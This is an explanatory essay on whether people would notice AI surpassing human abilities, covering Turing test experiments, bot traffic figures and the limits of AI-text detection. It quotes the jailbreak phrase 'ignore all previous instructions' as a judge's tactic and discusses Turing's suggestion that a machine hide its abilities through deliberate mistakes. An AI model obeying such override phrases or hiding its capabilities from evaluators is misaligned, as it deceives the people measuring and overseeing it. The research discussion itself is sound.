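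Proponents of this view are right that AI and humans have no overall ranking while each is better at something, but a side that is better at everything is ahead overall. Suppose one athlete runs faster and another throws farther. Which is better overall depends on how much weight running and throwing get. If the runner learns to throw farther too, she is better overall whatever the weights. In the same way, the date on which AI passes humans at the last ability on a list does not depend on how anyone weights the list.

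Critics can always add to the list of abilities AI must master, and the date it masters the last one may not matter much. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform society long before it matches humans at everything.

Abilities may also be uneven within a task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes in the same domain. A program might draft 98 out of 100 contracts better than a good lawyer does, but mistakenly sign over the client's house in the other two. It would have surpassed the lawyer by the number of better contracts, but probably not by the total losses from its mistakes. So the date when AI surpasses humans at even a single task depends on a rule for weighing errors. People can choose such a rule in advance, and employers do so informally when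 they decide whether to keep a brilliant but careless employee.

### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once machines have it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up as "AI is anything that has not been done yet", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. Altman observed the same effect with his own products, saying that a lot of people would have taken systems like GPT-4 for AGI ten years earlier, but that people now saw "a nice little chatbot".

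People treated chess, for example, as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people downgrade such abilities to keep humanity distinct. Another explanation is that Deep Blue showed people that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Before then, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the best players, but Deep Blue won without it.

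On either explanation, the AI effect starts when people recognise that a machine has surpassed them at something. People downgraded chess because they had noticed that a machine was better at it, and anyone can look up the date of the match. The effect is a bigger problem for a broad claim, such as that AGI has arrived, because people can raise the standard whenever a system gets close to meeting it.

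Writing the standard down beforehand helps people recognise when AI has met it. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten tasks that an AI must do at least as well as the best human experts to count as AGI. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists some of them, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Judges could argue for months over whether a screenplay was good enough. But if a system did all ten, anyone who then asked for an eleventh would clearly be changing the standard.

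### Growth seen from inside

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The mathematics supports this. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large after five years, whatever the starting year, and each year's increase will equal the total at the start of that year. Someone living through such growth can therefore feel at a turning point every year, so the feeling is not evidence that they have reached one.

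A curve with no special point can still pass a level that matters for some other reason. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it passes a human level of 100 after about 6.6 years, because 2 to the power 6.6 is roughly 100. The curve does not bend there, and its steepness does not show the date, so an observer has to measure the quantity and compare it with the human level.

Seth's point also depends on a constant doubling time. If AI began to speed up its own development, each doubling would take less time than the one before. People could measure that as it happened, though noisy data might hide it for a while.

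People may not be able to settle on a date in hindsight either. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Marcus as doubting that there will be a "single magic moment" that our descendants think of as the singularity. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, even after two centuries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, compares entering the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in crosses the *event horizon*, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, but everything seems the same to them as before.

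Bostrom's comparison makes a different point from Seth's, because an event horizon has an exact location and so is crossed at a definite moment, even though nobody feels it. For a non-rotating black hole of mass M, the horizon's radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. An astronaut who knew the mass and her own position could calculate when she had crossed the horizon, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

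Kapoor and Narayanan would say that there is no such boundary to calculate. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and they reject the idea of a critical point after which humans could no longer stay in control. Altman, by contrast, had already claimed that we are past the event horizon (Fortune, 2025). If Bostrom is right, Altman's claim could be true even though life still feels normal, but Altman still needs evidence for it.

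### Thresholds in a gradual process

The main reply to all these arguments is that a gradual process can still pass thresholds that matter, which people can define and date. A girl who grows steadily may become taller than her mother without either of them noticing the moment, but they can date it to within a few months using pencil marks on a door frame.

For AI, one such threshold is the point where AI does most AI research, since Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines. Kapoor and Narayanan concede more here than anywhere else. They expect that limited computing power, slow data collection and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas will hold back progress, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for AI that improves itself. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this threshold, which is a good reason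 to watch for it directly.

Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, calls the recent talk of a singularity nonsense, but he told Live Science that the point at which AI improves mainly by using AI is "slowly arriving". He finds this less remarkable than others do because programmers have long used software tools to make better ones.

How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of the work it takes over. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, done one task after another, and AI does a share *s* of that work almost instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − *s*) days for the rest, so the project runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

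| Share of the work done by AI | Days left for people | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

The speed-up does not jump when AI's share of the work passes 50%, so "most" is a fairly arbitrary place to draw the line. Automating the last few per cent speeds up the project far more than automating the first fifty. Someone worried about the pace of progress would do better to watch for a particular speed-up, such as tenfold. The same calculation applies to the bottlenecks that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. If 20 of the 100 days are spent waiting for computers or data, and AI cannot shorten the wait, the project can never run more than five times as fast.

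Dating the threshold requires repeated measurement. Suppose a laboratory estimates AI's share of its research every six months and gets 38%, 47% and 56%, each accurate to within five percentage points. The true share was at most 43% at the first reading and at least 51% at the third, so the laboratory can tell to within a year when AI passed half, which is precise enough for most purposes.

People would still disagree about how to define when AI is doing the research and when it is only helping. Riemer and Peter point out that every improvement AI makes to its own systems is still part of a training or engineering process that people started. A strict definition could therefore put AI's share of today's research at zero, however much of the code AI writes. If a laboratory fixed its definition before its first measurement, it at least could not move the date later by changing the definition.

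## What Turing tests show about telling machines from people

The argument that AI could surpass human abilities without people online noticing depends on people being unable to tell machines from humans. Researchers can test this directly, and the success of language models has led many of them to return to the Turing test. Many of the newest results favour the machines, but they need careful reading, because a machine can fool people often and still be distinguishable from a human.

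### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. His criterion compares the machine with a human impostor and has no fixed pass mark.

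Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that later writers often turned a figure of about this size into a pass mark. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the figure was only part of the prediction. If a machine barely fulfilled it, judges would still identify the machine correctly in seven games out of ten.

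Most researchers now leave out the man and the woman of Turing's original game and ask judges to tell a person from a machine. Some give the judge one chat partner at a time, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a judge who calls everyone human will miss every machine. The three-party version avoids this problem because the judge talks to two chat partners and knows that exactly one is a machine.

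### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen report the best-known three-party test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. Judges held two conversations side by side on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Conversations had a median of eight messages, so a judge typically saw about four replies from each side.

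Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games each model had a *persona prompt*, with instructions to write as a particular kind of person, in this case an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In others it had only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the judge that it was human and some background, such as recent news. For comparison, they also tested two weaker systems: GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

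The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

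The students did better than the Prolific participants against every system. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask each other about things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to chat for fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Over 396 games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time helped judges identify ELIZA, but not either of the language models.

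### What a score of 73% means

A judge who cannot tell the person from the machine can only guess, so a machine that is indistinguishable from people should be picked as the human about 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 was picked in 73% of 254 games, which guessing would almost never produce. The judges must have responded to some difference between the model and the people, but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time.

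In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes measuring how well a judge distinguishes machines from people by the judge's advantage, |2*a* − 1|, where *a* is the proportion of games the judge gets right. The advantage is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong.

| System | Judges right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (5 minutes) | 77% | 0.54 |
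| GPT-4.5 with persona (5 minutes) | 27% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 with persona (15 minutes) | 41% | 0.18 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona (5 minutes) | 44% | 0.12 |

By this measure, GPT-4.5 was almost as distinguishable from people as ELIZA was. LLaMa came closest to being indistinguishable, though it scored lower than GPT-4.5. But an average near 50%, like LLaMa's 56%, can hide groups of judges whose results differ from chance in opposite directions. The students did slightly better than chance against LLaMa, while the Prolific participants were right only 35% of the time, for an advantage of 0.30.

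Jones and Bergen answer the objection that a 73% win rate does not make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from people by pointing out that some people also come across as more human than others. A lively student, for example, might beat most of her classmates. The reply is fair, but the experiment included no games between two humans to show how large these differences are. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, the model's advantage came mostly from better instructions.

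Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, and that when judges do worse than chance, as they did in an earlier two-party test, it is a sign that the experiment was badly run. This seems too strict. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Turing's criterion also allows for this result, since it depends only on how often judges are wrong.

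### What judges asked and relied on

Judges in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected questions about chess and arithmetic. To explain their verdicts, judges most often cited the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some said they could just tell.

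Judges rarely asked the most useful questions. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The few who tried either may simply have been better judges. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about experiences such as falling in love. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not reliably help.

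Judges tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something. One judge reasoned that any AI would have known the answer. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models won by making mistakes as people do.

A Finnish experiment shows how badly judges' assumptions can mislead them. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish to be difficult for a language model because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. Thirty-six people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. At the end, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the model for the person and 3 were undecided.

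After every question, the judges gave a provisional verdict and a reason for it. Verdicts based on language were wrong far more often than right, mainly because judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. One judge, for example, pointed to a missing comma and a slangy word form. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but judges used them in only 24 of 178 exchanges.

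In this experiment the model also wrote its own persona prompt, after reading the same description of the game that the human players received. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required. The Finnish result suggests that newer models may need less help with this, although it comes from a small sample.

### Longer tests and better-informed judges

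Defenders of human judgement can reply that these judges had too little time, incentive or knowledge of the person they were looking for.

Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple Turing test with an enhanced one designed to give judges a better chance. In the simple test, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the enhanced test, they chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human witness worked together to expose the machine, and both earned a bonus if they succeeded. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the rules first. Against a model with a persona prompt, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple test and 71% in the enhanced one. Without the persona prompt, they were right 68% and 93% of the time.

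These are large improvements, but the enhanced test changed the time, format and incentives together, so it is unclear which change mattered. Each condition had only 29 to 41 judges. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in Jones and Bergen's LLaMa. Judges who can spot such a small model may not spot a stronger one.

Rahimov and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which judges usually identified the machine. They identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases with no time limit, and ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten with about seven minutes. Both studies tested older models than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test suggests that time alone does not explain the difference.

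Only LLaMa played both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute game with the same prompt and with judges from Prolific. Judges took it for the human in 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If the drop was real, judges made fewer mistakes with more time but still couldn't tell the machine from the person. They were right 44% of the time instead of 35%, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

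The Finnish games were longer still, at 30 to 100 minutes. But judges asked only about five questions on average, so they had plenty of time to think but little more evidence than the judges in San Diego. There were also only 33 definite verdicts, so the result is compatible with a true success rate from about a third to two thirds.

Judges who know the person well have a different kind of advantage. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the *Personal Imitation Game*, in which a judge chats with someone they know and with an impostor pretending to be that person. They built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues to take part. When the system competed against a human friend who was also pretending to be the author, judges chose the system in seven of ten rounds. When it competed against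 the real author, judges correctly chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues say. But 13 out of 20 is a success rate of 65%, and a larger study might well show that friends can tell the difference. The game also restricts players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would immediately expose the machine. Outside the game, a suspicious friend would ask that kind of question. Wellyanto and colleagues mention another test based on one volunteer's private messages, in which imitations did much better with strangers than with acquaintances.

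Shared experience seems to help people tell humans from machines, even among strangers. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

People's accuracy also depends on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told a real group discussion from one written by a language model 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier.

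The evidence that people cannot tell machines from humans is therefore strongest for short written chats between strangers, which are common online. Judges in a three-party test know that one of their two chat partners is a machine and are trying to identify it, while someone reading a forum has no such warning. But the forum reader may be able to look through years of an author's posts, which judges have not been able to do in any Turing test.

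### What a pass says about a crossing

AI has already surpassed the people it competed against on one narrow task: GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt was better than both groups of participants at getting a stranger to pick it as the human in a five-minute chat. Jones and Bergen recognised this as soon as they had analysed the games, because they knew which witness was the machine and had a human score to compare it with. The judges had neither piece of information and didn't notice, even though their choices supplied the evidence.

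The result does not extend to other abilities. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received the persona prompt, although its knowledge and reasoning were the same. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, which cannot write a computer program or translate a sentence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, rather than measuring intelligence directly.

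Turing knew that a machine could seem less human by being more able. He considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by setting it sums, because it would answer too quickly and accurately. He replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his paper's sample answers, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gives a total that is wrong by 100.

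A machine that follows this advice will score about the same whether it is as good at arithmetic as its opponent or a million times better. The same is true of any ability that people would find suspicious, including a wide knowledge of facts. So if AI surpassed humans at mathematics next year, Turing test scores might not change. A more capable machine would have to hide more of its ability, and a judge who saw through the disguise would report only that it was a machine.

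A machine can also pass a Turing test while lacking important human abilities. GPT-5 did well in fifteen-minute chats, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing new long-term memories. A short chat with a stranger does not test that ability.

### Are the judges just gullible?

One common criticism is that the Turing test measures human gullibility. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth explains that people might be easy to fool because they tend to project human qualities onto things that resemble humans only superficially, and fluent language encourages this more than almost anything else. He knows of nobody who thinks AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is conscious, although it works in much the same way as a language model. Seth is writing about consciousness, but someone who sees a mind behind any fluent text would also make a poor judge in a Turing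 test.

Gary Marcus, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, calls the enthusiasm for today's chatbots a dangerous echo of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities. In Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, he says that imitation "is not the essence of intelligence".

Gullibility of this kind would explain a good score in a two-party test better than it explains Jones and Bergen's results. A judge who sees a mind behind any fluent text would see one behind both the person's messages and the machine's, and would still have to choose between them, so GPT-4.5 would score near 50%, not 73%. The judges who preferred GPT-4.5 were wrong about how people write, more than they were credulous. Even the judges who voted for ELIZA often had reasons, and some thought that an AI would never be so rude.

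Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that Turing was well aware of the danger. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with something alive, and that whether people see intelligence in a thing depends partly on their own state of mind and training. Gonçalves argues that Turing never meant to reward simple tricks. On his reading, a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and its human failings should come from learning. This would rule out ELIZA, and perhaps also a model instructed to use slang. This reading is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark about deliberate mistakes, but it fits his wider interest in machines that learn.

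Gonçalves also thinks that passing the Turing test is scientifically important, because it showed that a machine can master language by learning from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He doubts that anyone would have said before then that using language requires no intelligence. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Marcus that a good imitator may lack other abilities.

Gonçalves's explanation of why Turing wanted ordinary judges bears most directly on whether people would recognise the moment AI surpasses human abilities. People are less inclined to see intelligence in something they can explain, and experts can explain how a machine works. Experts would therefore tend to deny that a machine was intelligent however well it performed, which is the AI effect. If ordinary people could no longer tell the machine from a person, the result would also mark a change in public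 opinion that experts might be too close to notice.

Turing expected people to accept that machines think around the time machines could pass his test. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Machines have since passed several versions of his test, but people still dispute whether they think.

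## How machine activity online can be detected

Websites and researchers have more evidence than judges in a Turing test, who see only a short conversation. They can use server logs, archives of millions of pages and years of an account's activity to estimate how much online activity is automated. Sometimes they can also establish whether a machine wrote a particular post or runs a particular account.

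### Automated traffic

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many of the world's websites, reported in June 2026 that bots made 57.5% of web requests and people 42.5%. A request is the message a program sends to ask a website for a page. Most of these bots have no need to pose as people. In *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, Shrivastava distinguishes crawlers, which copy pages for search engines or for training AI, from fetchers, which look something up because a user asked an assistant, and agents, which do longer tasks such as comparing flights.

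Measuring online activity by the number of requests gives bots a lot of weight. A person who spends ten minutes reading an article may request one page, while an AI assistant comparing hotel prices for that person may request fifty in a few seconds.

There is no agreed date for when bots overtook people online, even by a measure as simple as the number of requests. Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, announced in June that bots had passed people for the first time in the internet's history, sooner than he had predicted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*. But Cloudflare's figures for 2025 already had people in the minority. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives people 43.5%, AI bots 4.2%, Google's crawler 4.5% and other bots 47.9%. Those figures cover only requests for HTML, the code of the page itself, as Cloudflare's *2025 Year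 in Review* explains, so the June figure may count something different. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts bots at 51% of traffic in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

Imperva, part of the defence and technology group Thales, classes most automated traffic as hostile. It attributes 40% of internet traffic to bad bots and 13% to benign ones, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Many bad bots guess passwords, look for security holes or copy data in bulk without writing to anyone. AI agents still accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic by the end of 2025, compared with 67.5% for training crawlers, according to figures from the security firm Human Security in TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*.

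Cloudflare, Imperva and Human Security all sell protection against bots, so they benefit when customers worry about bots. Each also sees mainly the traffic that passes through its own systems. Their totals may still be roughly right, but they don't measure how many of the people who seem to be online are machines.

### Machine-written text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of such text so far, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The share is 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

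AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, and on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. About 6% of pages on American government and university sites contained it.

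The Pew Research Center, which does not sell detectors, published a much lower estimate. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Many of the pages they studied are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the figure was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, according to Pew's notes on its method, and those pages may not be typical.

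Two teams used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, a month apart, but Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages was more than three times Pew's. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues set a different threshold for a flag, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and corrected for the detector's mistakes. For missed text alone to explain the gap, the detector would have to miss more than two-thirds of AI pages at Pew's threshold. In one standard test, it missed 28% of the English AI text at the threshold that Visokay and colleagues used. The safest estimate is that AI wrote or helped write between a tenth and a third of English pages.

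Both teams also depend on a detector from Pangram, which sells a commercial version. Visokay and colleagues added a second, unrelated detector called Binoculars, but on real web pages it flagged AI text hardly more often than human text, so it provided little independent confirmation.

Neither survey covers pages behind a login, which rules out much of social media. Visokay and colleagues also exclude standalone posts and comments because detectors are unreliable on very short text. Believers in the dead internet theory are mostly talking about these parts of the internet.

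### How detectors judge a text

Most text detectors, including Open Pangram, are classifiers. Developers train them on many examples labelled as human or machine, and they learn differences in word choice and sentence structure. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models to measure how predictable each successive word is, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. It then adjusts for how predictable text on that subject would be anyway.

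Visokay and colleagues tested these detectors on texts of known origin. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts that each detector identified.

| Detector | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram | 72% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 73% | 15% |
| Pangram 4 (commercial) | about 87% | 71% |

The 87% figure is calculated from the reported overlap between the two Pangram detectors. Models from around 2023 produced most of the AI text in these collections, so the rates for current models could be higher or lower.

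A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of human items that it wrongly labels as machine-made. Visokay and colleagues measured it on web pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text online. They set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human text in the test collections. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, perhaps because website templates triggered it. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. For some detectors, the false positive rate may therefore be several times higher on the open web than on a clean test collection.

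Some people are also very good at recognising machine-written text. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people who often use language models for writing to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one. The Turing-test judges who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people saw only a few short chat messages, and few of them had this kind of practice, which may explain why they did worse. Paying five experienced readers to judge every article would be impossible for millions of pages.

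Amateurs often try to identify AI text by a single clue, such as the em dash. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appear about twice as often in recent web pages as in pages from 2023, and that words such as "delve" have more than doubled in frequency. These changes are good evidence that AI text has spread across the web, but they can't reliably show whether AI wrote a particular page, since plenty of people use em dashes.

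Even a good detector may not settle an individual case. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding. The judges cannot tell from the flag alone whether the detector is wrong or the author is lying.

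### How often a flag is right

When a detector flags an account as a machine, the chance that it is right depends on how common machines are as well as on the detector. Suppose a website has 10,000 accounts and uses a detector that catches 90% of machines and wrongly flags 1% of people.

| Machines among the accounts | Machines flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
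| 500 (5%) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but people so outnumber machines in the second that the 1% of people it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of machines it catches. If the website banned every flagged account, more than two-thirds of the banned accounts would belong to people. A higher false positive rate also makes flags less reliable. At the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues measured on English pages, only about half the flags in the first row would be right.

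The website could require flags from two detectors. If each had the rates above and their mistakes were independent, 81% of machines would be flagged by both, but only one person in 10,000 would be, and about 98% of the double flags in the second row would be correct. These figures depend heavily on the mistakes being independent. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same texts as Open Pangram, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed.

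It is easier to estimate how many machines are on a forum than to identify them, so people could know quite accurately how much of it was automated without knowing which members were machines. In the second row, the detector flags 1.445% of all accounts, nearly three times the true share of machines. Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct this by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate: (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives 0.5%. Visokay and colleagues' model is a much more elaborate version of this correction.

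### A ceiling on detection

Better detectors help only as long as human and machine text differ. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit that applies to every possible detector.

The limit concerns a detector's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The limit also uses the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine text. If texts are sorted into two piles, TV is the largest amount by which the share of machine texts in the first pile can exceed the share of human texts in it, across all possible ways of sorting. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identical in distribution and 1 if they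 never overlap.

The formula, as *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives it, is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The texts a detector flags are one such pile, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine texts. Adding up the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. The website's detector above, with rates of 90% and 1%, would require a TV of at least 0.89.

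Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text fell as language models became more advanced, which suggests that detection will become harder. But current machine text still differs enough from human text that the ceiling on detector performance matters little. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine texts in its test. If it wrongly flags human texts in those languages as rarely as it flagged old web pages, the TV for non-English text must be about 0.7 or more. A future model that matched human writing exactly would lower the ceiling to 0.5, which is no better than chance, but developers may have little reason to build one because customers want good writing more than typical human writing.

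The main reply is that a detector can often examine several texts from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that if human and machine text differ at all, enough samples from the same source make reliable detection possible. As the number of samples grows, the total variation distance between collections of human and machine samples approaches its maximum of 1 exponentially fast.

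Suppose that 60% of a machine's posts contain a certain phrase and 40% of a person's do. One post is weak evidence, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.2. But over many posts by the same author, the observed rate tends to settle near 60% or 40%, so a detector can check whether the phrase appears in more than half of them.

| Posts from one account | TV | Ceiling on AUROC |
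|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

These figures assume that the posts are independent. Posts by one author usually resemble each other, so a real detector would need more of them. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the result still holds when samples are not independent, although the number required is different.

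The two results are consistent. A reader may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a single anonymous comment, however good the software, while a platform with a thousand posts from one account could probably find out. But the platform has to know that all the posts came from one source. If a person writes half of them and a machine the rest, or if a machine writes ten posts from each of a hundred accounts, the samples are less useful until someone works out which posts share a source.

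### Watermarks and signed records

A developer can make its own model's text easier to detect by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two new halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. About 100 words in a 200-word human text would be favoured by chance. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that and would almost never happen by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that a watermark can raise the upper limit on detection close to 1, or perfect detection, because it deliberately makes machine text different from human text.

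Watermarking AI-generated text requires the model's developer to add the watermark, and whoever checks for it needs the detection key or a service that uses it. A watermark can show that text came from a particular company's model, but text without one may come from a person or from any model that does not add one.

A *provenance record* documents where a file came from. A camera or editing program can attach a note of when it made the file and what it changed, with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone check that the note is genuine. Such records are more useful for photographs than for forum posts, which people can type anywhere. Most files still have none, so a missing record is little evidence of where a file came from.

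Some AI companies' bots now sign the requests they send to websites, so that the sites can confirm which company sent them. Help Net Security expects this to become more common. But signing is voluntary, and operators who run their own models don't have to declare them, which leaves a lot of AI traffic unverified.

### Behaviour, networks and proof of personhood

Websites can also detect automation from what an account does, rather than what it writes. An account that loads forty pages a minute, or posts around the clock for a week, is probably automated. AI agents are harder to detect this way because they often work through ordinary browsers and behave much like normal users. Many websites don't catch even simpler bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection and so has an interest in the result, found that nearly two-thirds of the websites it tested failed every bot test (Pogorelec, 2026,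 *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*).

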